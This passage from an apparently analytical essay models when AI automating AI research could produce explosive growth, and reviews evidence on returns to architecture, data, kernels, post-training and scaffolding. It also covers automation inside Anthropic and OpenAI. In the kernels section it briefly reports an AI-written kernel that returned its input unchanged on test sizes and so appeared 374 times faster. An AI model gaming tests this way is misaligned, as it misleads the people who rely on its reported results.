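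In principle, data could distinguish between the rules. With a constant mix and growing research, r stays constant if gains multiply, rises if the activities are substitutes or share a stock, and falls if they are complements. A test would need a long data series for each activity, but most estimates for AI software rest on a single average growth rate. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

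### When AI automates only some of the activities

The threshold of one assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI does all the work in some activities and a fixed number of humans do the rest. For each automated activity, the earlier equation E = cA becomes E_i = k_iA, with a separate constant k_i.

Start with gains that multiply. If growth is steady, the two sides of an automated activity's law of motion balance when

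growth rate of A_i = r_i × (growth rate of A)

The activities with a fixed human workforce continue to improve, but their growth rates fall towards zero. Adding up the growth rates of the automated activities gives

growth rate of A = (sum of automated r_i) × (growth rate of A)

Growth can remain steady only if the exponents of the automated activities sum to exactly one. As with a single activity, acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if the sum is greater than one. If the gains are weighted, the sum uses each exponent multiplied by its weight.

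An aggregate exponent above one is thus not enough for an explosion while humans still do some of the work. If five activities each have an exponent of 0.24, the aggregate is 1.2, but automating four of them gives only 0.96, which is below the threshold of one. An explosion could not happen until AI automated the fifth activity as well.

Falling just short of the threshold can still bring very fast progress if human research continues to grow. Let S be the sum of the automated exponents and H the sum of the others. Steady growth is then

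growth rate of A = H × (growth rate of human research) / (1 − S)

In the same example, if human research grows by 10% a year, software efficiency grows by 12% a year before automation. After AI has automated four activities, the long-run growth rate is 0.24 × 10% / 0.04, or 60% a year. Growth approaches that rate slowly when S is close to one, so progress could speed up for a long time without being self-sustaining.

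The condition depends on how the activities combine. The exponents in the table assume a constant mix, separate exponents of 0.4 and 0.8, and, where a rule uses them, equal initial weights or contributions. For the shared stock, β is 1.

| How activities combine | r at the start | After 10 times the research | After 100 times | Long run | Automation needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
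| Gains multiply | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | Automated exponents sum to more than 1 |
| Substitutes | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | At least one automated activity has an exponent above 1 |
| Complements | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.40 | AI automates every activity, and each has an exponent above 1 |
| Shared stock | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | At least one automated activity has an exponent above 1 |

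For substitutes and the shared stock, the condition in the last column describes the eventual outcome. An automated activity with an exponent above one may at first contribute too little to speed up overall progress. With a shared stock, acceleration begins only when the automated activities' λ values, weighted by contribution share, sum to more than the mean β of all the activities. If β is 0.65 for every activity and the automated activity has a λ of 0.8, that activity must account for more than 81% of current progress before the growth rate starts to rise.

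Sustained acceleration is hardest to achieve when research activities are complements. If humans still do the research in one indispensable activity, automating the others produces what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that stalls once the unautomated activity accounts for nearly all the cost. In their model, gains in the automated activity eventually have almost no effect on overall efficiency, however large they are.

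Scaffolding may be an example. An AI agent can redesign its scaffolding in seconds, which makes this one of the fastest feedback loops. Ord expects such a loop to run out of gains quickly if the model inside the scaffolding stays the same, because the loop improves only a small part of what makes AI better at research.

### The innovation-network condition

Under the partial-automation rule, better software contributes equally to every automated activity. In reality, some links between activities are stronger than others, and some run through things other than software, such as chips or investment. A general condition has to cover any pattern of links.

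*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) gives the simplest case, a loop with two links. In the model, ideas raise output, part of which becomes capital, and capital does the automated part of research, which produces new ideas. The paper reproduces a short proof by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which Jones requested because the proof in his earlier paper with Aghion and Benjamin Jones contained an error.

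Capital and ideas each have diminishing returns, which the proof removes by replacing each quantity with a suitable power of itself. This leaves two numbers, one for how strongly ideas raise capital and one for how strongly capital raises ideas. Growth explodes if their product, the "loop gain", is above one. In Jones's example, capital does half the tasks in both production and research, and research gets harder with a difficulty parameter of 0.5. An explosion then requires that a 1% increase in ideas directly raise output by more than 0.5%.

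The numbers multiply because the links form a chain. Cunningham and colleagues show that when separate loops start from the same stock, the strengths along each loop multiply, and the resulting products are then added together.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson and Houlden with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, extends the analysis to a network of research sectors. Its model is semi-endogenous, meaning that ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs a growing amount of research. Research and automation in one sector can raise the productivity of research in others. Two feedback loops oppose the diminishing returns. In the technological loop, better technology makes research more productive across sectors. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth is explosive if the two loops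 together overcome the diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition using a matrix in which each row and each column stands for one stock, such as software efficiency or experiment compute. Each entry gives the percentage by which improvement in the row's stock speeds up when the column's stock rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than one. This eigenvalue is the factor by which a set of improvements grows each time they are multiplied by the matrix, once their proportions stop changing.

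The sum rule for multiplying gains is a special case. We can divide out each activity's own diminishing returns without changing the threshold. A 1% gain in any activity then raises total efficiency by 1%, and so raises the AI labour in every automated activity by 1%. Every entry in an automated activity's row is therefore r_i, and every entry in a human activity's row is zero. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is the sum of the automated exponents.

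In the network, the exponents add because better software in each activity speeds up research in both. With exponents of 0.4 and 0.8 and both activities automated, the eigenvalue is 1.2. If better software in each activity helped only that activity's own researchers, the matrix would have entries only on its diagonal, and the eigenvalue would be the larger exponent, 0.8. Two activities that would each fizzle out alone can therefore produce an explosion together, but only if they speed each other up.

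Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to five stocks: software efficiency, training compute, data, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. Under a few simplifying assumptions, the condition is that three parts must add up to more than one. The first part is the software feedback loop. In the second, AI's economic output leads to more training compute and data, and in the third, that output leads to more compute for research. If AI has no effect on economic output, only the software loop remains. The second part can in theory produce an acceleration without any contribution from software research.

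Davidson and colleagues quantify the network using labour's share of income, the diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. They report the results in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter article for general readers. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. At 8%, the economy's steady growth rate already doubles, because the effect of automation increases steeply near the threshold.

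Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production, because returns have historically diminished much less in hardware than elsewhere. In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues combine full automation of software research with 5% automation in all other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

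These thresholds are not comparable with the sum rule for software, because that rule holds hardware fixed, while in this model chips improve and investment grows. The 13% threshold applies to the whole economy, so automating 13% of software research would not meet it. The network also has only one sector for AI software, with one degree of diminishing returns, so it does not separate kernels from architecture or data. The same mathematics could separate them, but each activity would need its own exponent and links to the others.

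The low threshold also depends on how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues assume that the outputs of human and AI tasks multiply, with weights that sum to one. Under that assumption, enough AI labour can always make up for slow progress in the tasks that only humans can do. If the tasks are complements, each further increase in AI labour has less effect, and the acceleration gradually fades. An economy only just above the threshold may still take many decades to reach the dramatic phase.

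Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks an important feature of AI's economics, but argue that they need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's model has the same requirement. When research activities complement one another, whether growth becomes explosive therefore depends on both the exponents and how soon AI reaches the activities that hold the others back.

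## What is known about the returns to each kind of AI research?

No published study estimates a separate returns exponent for architecture, data, kernels, post-training or scaffolding. Researchers have measured how much some of these activities contributed to past progress, and how fast some are improving now. A returns exponent also depends on how fast research input grew, so neither measurement is enough to calculate one.

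These quantities can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Over five years, better data makes software 8 times as efficient (three doublings), while research on data grows 64-fold (six doublings). Better kernels make software twice as efficient (one doubling), while kernel research grows by only 41% (half a doubling). Data contributed three times as many doublings as kernels did, but its exponent is only 0.5 (three doublings divided by six), compared with 2 for kernels. If the laboratory then quadruples its kernel team, kernels improve faster for a while because of the hiring, but the exponent is still 2.

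Estimates of the returns to each kind of AI research nearly always lack a figure for the input, because AI companies do not publish how many people or chips they assign to each activity. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research, but even those figures would not separate data work from kernel work. The output is also uncertain, even for all activities combined. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the simulations' other inputs.

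### Architecture and training methods

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of past gains. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and the paper examines which innovations were responsible. It measures each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computing power the old method needs to match the new one.

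The team began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, it replaced modern components with older ones. These components included the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the network during training, and the method of encoding word order. Most gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to the Transformer from an older network called the LSTM, they gave a gain of a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. In doublings, that is 3.0 instead of 4.4, so gains within this activity overlap considerably.

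Adding published estimates for three other innovations, including better datasets, raises the total to about 76, which is still only about 1/290 of the gain the team was trying to explain.

Most of the shortfall, the team argues, comes from scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with the computing power used in training. To test this, it trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to 29 million parameters with varying amounts of computing power, C. The avoidable part of a model's error, meaning the part above the minimum that any model must make, fell as a power of C:

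LSTM: avoidable error ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer: avoidable error ∝ C^(−0.093)

When the two errors are equal, the saving from using a Transformer is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computing power. The saving therefore nearly doubles each time C rises tenfold.

In the experiments, the saving from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers grew with scale from a factor of 7.9 to 29. The team extrapolates this to about 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023. The 2022 correction of the balance between model size and training data, whose benefit also depends on scale, saved a further factor of 3.7. The team calculated this figure from published formulas, assuming that developers had been following the earlier, mistaken advice. All the remaining innovations together saved a factor of 2.6.

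These factors multiply to a total gain of about 3,360. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which the team applied their results. The team calculates that if the gap between the two powers of C were 25% narrower or wider, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two big changes would still account for most of the gain.

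Scale may matter even more than these results suggest. The team counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites much larger gains from two studies, sevenfold at 10^22 arithmetic operations in one and twentyfold at 10^20 in the other. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with scale.

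The rate of progress is hard to define because it depends on both the baseline and the scale of comparison. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues show that in a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computing power than the last but otherwise the same, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. For training runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain by 2023 is about 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, compared with 11.7 doublings at the largest scale. With the same research input, the smaller gain implies an exponent about 37% as high as the larger one does, a difference that becomes important if the supply of hardware stops growing.

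Two large discoveries in a decade are too few to show whether the returns to architecture research have diminished. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. That looks slow after the Transformer, but when a field advances through rare breakthroughs, its returns will always seem to have diminished between them.

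Training efficiency also leaves out much of what this research is meant to achieve. Some of the changes tested in the ablations barely save computing power but make training less likely to break down. Others let a model handle long documents, a benefit that Byrnes considers very important but can't quantify.

### Data

Measured efficiency has risen greatly since 2018, though the network and the training method have changed little. Epoch AI's best guess is that all software progress in training raises efficiency by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI attributes the discrepancy partly to scale dependence and partly to better data.

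The case for data draws heavily on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge compares Qwen3, an open model from 2025, with Llama 2, from 2023. Their architectures are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes this to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks developers test. Laboratories also spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

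Epoch AI adds the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also does more to help developers reproduce existing capabilities with little compute than to help them reach new ones. Epoch AI is not fully convinced by the data argument either, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

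Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to test directly whether the new designs or the new data help more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar test a year later in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and texts, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

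Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data helped as much as multiplying computing power by 12.0, a gain of 51% a year. The same change in recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7, or 24% a year.

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and from recipes as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the combined saving in computing power was smaller than the product of the separate savings. When Patel and Han changed data and recipe together, efficiency rose by 57% a year, or a factor of about 15 over six years, while the separate factors of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44. Measured in doublings, the joint gain is about 71% of the sum of the separate gains, close to the 67% in the ablations by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. If larger models behave the same way, adding the exponents of these activities without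 weights would overstate the aggregate. Weights of about 0.7 would fit both experiments.

Comparing the exponents for data and recipes using these annual rates requires knowing how fast research on each grew. The exponent for data would be about 1.9 times the exponent for recipes if both kinds of research had grown equally fast, and the two would be equal if data research had grown 1.9 times as fast. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Millidge thinks it plausible that spending on data labelling grows three- to fourfold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold growth in laboratory staff that Tadepalli uses. But labelling by human experts is different work from the web page filtering that Patel and Han tested, so dividing the growth rate from their tests by the growth rate of labelling spending would not give a meaningful exponent.

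The choice of test matters too. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older, smaller collection from 2019. Patel and Han think this is because their tests mostly reward knowledge of ordinary English web text. The collections might have ranked differently on a programming test.

Data gains of this kind may be running out. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by selecting from a fixed archive. Larger models may also benefit less from selection. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs but a large one can spare, and strict filtering leaves so little text that a large model has to train on it many times. One study that Tillman cites found that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at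 all. Chan and colleagues note that internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of AI progress.

Developers can respond by making new data. In mathematics and programming, they already train models on the models' own successful attempts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow an acceleration without stopping it. This is a prediction, and nobody has measured how the returns to making new data change as developers make more. There is fairly good evidence of diminishing returns to filtering web text, but almost none for making new data, on which laboratories now spend billions.

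### Kernels

Byrnes offers a rough breakdown of progress in training language models that includes low-level code. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, low-level optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8. If hardware is left out, low-level optimisation would account for about 20% of the remaining halvings in cost. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, presents the split only as a plausibility check.

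Kernel research has the clearest ceiling of the five activities, because code can't run faster than the chip's peak speed. Code that runs at 40% of the peak can become at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as fast (1.3 doublings), unless engineers change the chip or the calculation, for example by storing numbers less precisely. If kernel research has an exponent of 0.24, an equal fifth of an aggregate exponent of 1.2, it could grow about 45-fold before the code reached peak speed. After that, the exponent for this calculation on this chip would be zero.

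A faster kernel also speeds up only its own part of the work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes programs, tests them and builds on the best. The agent sped up an important kernel in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The kernel therefore took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. The agent also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention calculation, by up to 32.5%.

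Newer results show how much the gain depends on earlier tuning. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent optimise an attention kernel for Nvidia's B200 chip over seven days. It explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions. The best was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own version. Experts had spent months optimising both. On Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention, the agent's kernel was up to 4.1 times as fast as the existing one.

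*JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a different agent. The agent had a goal and some rules but no special tools or advice about kernels. Its kernels beat the best open-source ones on 8 of 10 calculations. The biggest gain, a factor of 2.34, was again on Gated DeltaNet. The worst result was on the main attention calculation, where its kernels ran at 77% of the speed of the expert version.

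This is good evidence of diminishing returns, since the kernels that experts had already worked on most were the hardest to improve. But estimating an exponent would require a record of how much work went into each kernel and how much faster each addition of work made it, like the test records that the developers of the chess program Stockfish kept.

Some reported speed-ups are also misleading. Chen, Peng and colleagues mention a kernel, written by an AI model, that returned its input unchanged for the sizes in the test and so appeared to be 374 times as fast. Genuine speed-ups can also be smaller in real use than in tests. According to *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), this happens when developers time a kernel on a few sizes of input, as they often do. In that project, which built attention kernels for two generations of Nvidia chips, several of the decisive gains came from outside the kernels.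 One came from removing an unnecessary copying step that took about 38 microseconds each time the program called the kernel.

Kernel research continues despite its ceiling because the calculations and the chips keep changing. FlashAttention has needed substantial redesign for successive generations of chips, and new architectures such as Gated DeltaNet need their own kernels. Byrnes describes how this work can be indispensable to progress but not show up in the statistics. For example, a company might run its chips at 60% of peak speed, then buy more and fall to 40% because so many chips are difficult to connect. If its engineers bring the figure back up to 60%, they have made the software 1.5 times as efficient on the new cluster, but an outsider who compares the two years sees no change.

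### Post-training and scaffolding

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) was the first systematic attempt to measure the gains from post-training, prompting and scaffolding. It surveyed techniques of each kind and converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original run.

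| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of original | Running cost, as multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| An agent that plans, remembers and retries | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
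| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Training a model on human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions | About 0.3% | 1 |

These gains are large but narrow. Training on human examples and ratings, which was worth a factor of 3,900 at following instructions, brought no improvement on many other language tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from papers that introduced the techniques, so they have low confidence in any single number. They did not know how much the techniques would achieve combined. They also left out the labour that went into developing the techniques, which is needed to estimate an exponent.

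The comparison also depends on how much compute an agent takes to run. If AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips, an agent that takes 80 times as much compute to run leaves room for only one eightieth as many AI researchers. Each would have to be much better at research to make up for the smaller number, and a gain on a programming test equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute does not show whether they would be.

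The largest advance since then came from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, though these models also cost much more to run. Tillman thinks this reinforcement learning has probably produced the largest gain in AI performance of the last few years.

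A one-off factor of ten doesn't show a yearly rate, however, and Epoch AI says there is too little public data on the computing power used in post-training to estimate a trend. The only annual figure it lists for post-training is Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year, which Anthropic gave without explaining its reasoning.

It is also unclear whether the returns to post-training are diminishing. Reinforcement learning only works if the model already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Small models also stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Tillman thinks the gains probably grow with the scale of the model, but no experiment has measured this cleanly. If they do, the returns to post-training could look steady only because the underlying models keep getting bigger.

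The best recent evidence on scaffolding comes from the kernel experiments. Chen, Ye and colleagues compared their agent with three earlier systems in which a language model only suggested code and a fixed program decided what to test and keep. Their agent made those decisions itself, and it did about 31% better than the best of the three when given the same amount of time.

Chen, Peng and colleagues then tested whether specialised scaffolding still helps a more recent model. They rebuilt KDA, a system that gives an agent reference material on kernels, diagnostic tools and a prescribed way of working. When each kernel had to handle only one input size, the kernels that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote with the rebuilt system ran at 95% of the speed of those it wrote without it. The scaffolding still helped when a kernel had to handle every size in the specification. Part of the result may reflect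 an imperfect copy, because KDA's developers had not released all their instructions and the rebuilt system did not match their published kernels.

If this finding holds more widely, scaffolding differs from the other activities because some of its gains are temporary. Some scaffolding makes up for a weakness in the model, and it loses its value once a later model lacks that weakness. The law of motion, however, assumes that software efficiency is never lost once gained. Adding up past gains from scaffolding would therefore overstate how much of the current level of efficiency depends on it. An exponent for scaffolding would have to account for this depreciation, and none of the usual models do.

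### The falling cost of a fixed score

Gains from all five activities can lower the cost of running a model that reaches a given score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates this cost for many models by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a test. The token count matters because reasoning models may be priced lower per token but produce many more tokens. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value.

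To isolate the contribution of software, the team looked only at open-weight models, whose prices competition keeps close to running cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year. Tadepalli's figure of 3.2 covers the same months and also uses open-weight prices, so it is not independent confirmation.

The rate varied greatly with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. Savings may come quickly when a capability is new and then slow down, which would be a sign of diminishing returns. Another explanation, suggested by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, is that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs help stronger models more.

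Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason for the threefold gain. As the best models improve, developers use them to train small models to do what only large ones could do before. If so, most of the gain comes from data research, and further gains would slow if the best models stopped improving. Nobody has tested this by measuring how much each research activity contributed to the gain.

The cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues held the cost of running the GPQA Diamond test constant, scores improved about half as fast. The best scores therefore overstate the progress that came from software research, because part of it came from higher spending.

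The confidence ratings in the table are judgements about the size of past gains. They do not apply to the exponents, which have not been measured for any of the five activities.

| Activity | Evidence on gains | Known ceiling | Evidence on diminishing returns | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training methods | About 3,360-fold by 2023, extrapolated and mostly from two changes; 3.7-fold from 2019 to 2025 in small models | None known | Most changes since 2017 are small, but breakthroughs are too rare to show a trend | Medium for small models, low for the largest |
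| Data | 12-fold from 2019 to 2025 in small models | The stock of web text limits filtering; none known for newly made data | Filtering seems to help large models less; no measurements for new data | Medium for small models, low for the largest |
| Kernels | A few per cent on the most heavily tuned kernels, up to 4.1-fold on others | The chip's peak speed: at most 2.5-fold for code that runs at 40% of it | Strong for a given chip and calculation; new chips and architectures renew the gains | High for single kernels, low for whole training runs |
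| Post-training | More than 5-fold for most techniques by 2023, on particular tests; about 10-fold from early reasoning models | None known | Too little public data to show a trend | Low |
| Scaffolding | Over 10-fold on one programming test, at 80 times the running cost; 31% in a 2026 comparison of kernel-writing systems | None known | A newer model gained nothing from specialised scaffolding on narrow tasks | Low |

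## Which kinds of AI research does AI automate first?

The main hypothesis is that AI will first automate research where trials take few resources, results come quickly and a computer can score them. If so, automation should increase the share of research that has fast feedback.

There are good reasons to expect this order. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a program can score, so models get a lot of practice at them. On these tasks, an agent can also try hundreds of variations and keep the best without waiting for a person to review each one, and a failed trial wastes little. Chan and colleagues similarly think AI may well automate AI research as a whole before most other work, partly because the field has many clear measures of success.

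The hypothesis predicts that, of the five activities, AI will automate kernel work first. Scaffolding comes next, along with post-training for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Data work falls in the middle, because an agent can filter text with little compute but has to train a model to find out whether the filter helped. Architecture changes that help only in large models come last, along with post-training for qualities that people have to rate. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on automation, but they categorize their work differently, so the evidence for this order is indirect.

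### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

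This closely resembles kernel work, since the model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. But Anthropic compares the result with only a few hours of human effort. When the agents in the experiments described above worked on attention kernels that experts had tuned for months, they either beat the experts' versions by a few per cent or failed to match them.

Agents have also done well in post-training research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, human researchers and Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing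 power.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, though humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Assuming the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many working hours. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. Small models made the research fast enough for agents to do, but success on them did not reliably predict success at full scale.

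The evidence on debugging is mixed. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the one responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Feedback was immediate, because a job either crashed or kept running. OpenAI tests its models on debugging problems from its own research, and Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Research bugs can be harder than crashes because a faulty program may keep running and produce wrong results, which leaves the agent with no clear signal that it has found the cause.

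Benchmarks are better at confirming the hypothesis than at refuting it. Researchers build them from tasks that finish in a reasonable time and can be scored, which favours fast-feedback research. A high score shows that AI can do such work, but it is no evidence that AI does worse at slow research, which the benchmark leaves out. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also concludes in a November 2026 update that the skills used in AI research are getting harder to test as models improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

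### Automation inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Company records of daily work cover tasks that no benchmark includes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Favaro and Wright, divides the company's AI research and development into 378 task categories. It weights each category by the staff time it takes and uses Anthropic's own models to rate how far Claude has automated it.

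In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Eastmoney's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) reports that AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the tasks. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work.

Testing the hypothesis requires ratings for individual tasks, which Anthropic did not publish. An average of 26% could mean that Claude leads nearly all the kernel work and almost none of the architecture work, or that it leads about a quarter of each. Estimates of overall speed have the same limitation because they combine every kind of research. For example, an independent assessment reported by AP (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier.

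*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) sorts OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The phases come from a classification of research tasks in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026).

In January the largest category of agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of everything, and their work on technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. This fits the hypothesis, because a program can test code in minutes, while researchers may need months to find out whether a plan was good. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, which exaggerates the contrast, because a one-page plan for six months of research may take thousands of lines of code to carry out.

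In November OpenAI added estimated success rates for different types of work. Agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They succeeded in only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

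A simple version of the hypothesis predicts the opposite, because a large training run is among the slowest and most expensive trials in AI research, whereas an engineer can often time a piece of inference code in minutes. The simple version probably fails because the speed of feedback depends on the task rather than the project it belongs to. An agent monitoring a run reads a stream of measurements and notices when one goes wrong, which it can do in minutes even if the run lasts for months.

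Kernel benchmarks isolate a single calculation with a known right answer, whereas serving software is a large system in which a change to one part can cause problems in another. An agent that does well on the benchmarks may therefore still fail when it has to fit a new kernel into the rest of the software. The two success rates may also differ because the tasks differ in difficulty. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the inference tasks as complex, and researchers may give agents harder problems in coding than in monitoring.

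The five activities are therefore too broad for a simple ranking. AI seems likely to automate some of the work in every activity, including large training runs, before it automates all the work in any of them. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, since they show AI collaborating on nearly everything but not yet doing any of it fully autonomously.

### Work that staff would not otherwise have done

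Automation also changes what people decide to work on. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. They used Claude in 59% of their daily work, so roughly 16% of all their work was work they would not have done without it.

The additional work included documentation, tests, small tools, and exploratory projects that would not have been worth doing by hand. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. In a larger example from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

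The interviews also show that staff tend to give Claude tasks whose results they can check easily, or where a mistake would do little harm. One employee praised it for work where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Most kept high-level design for themselves, and they reported the smallest productivity gains in design and planning. These choices are direct evidence that easy checking matters, which is one part of the hypothesis.

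The survey is weaker evidence that AI helps some of the five activities more than others. Much of the additional work was general maintenance, which helps both kernel engineers and data researchers. The answers are also employees' own estimates, from a time when Claude Opus 4 was among the company's best models. The kinds of work Claude did were already changing then, with design or planning involved in 10% of its coding sessions, up from 1% six months earlier.

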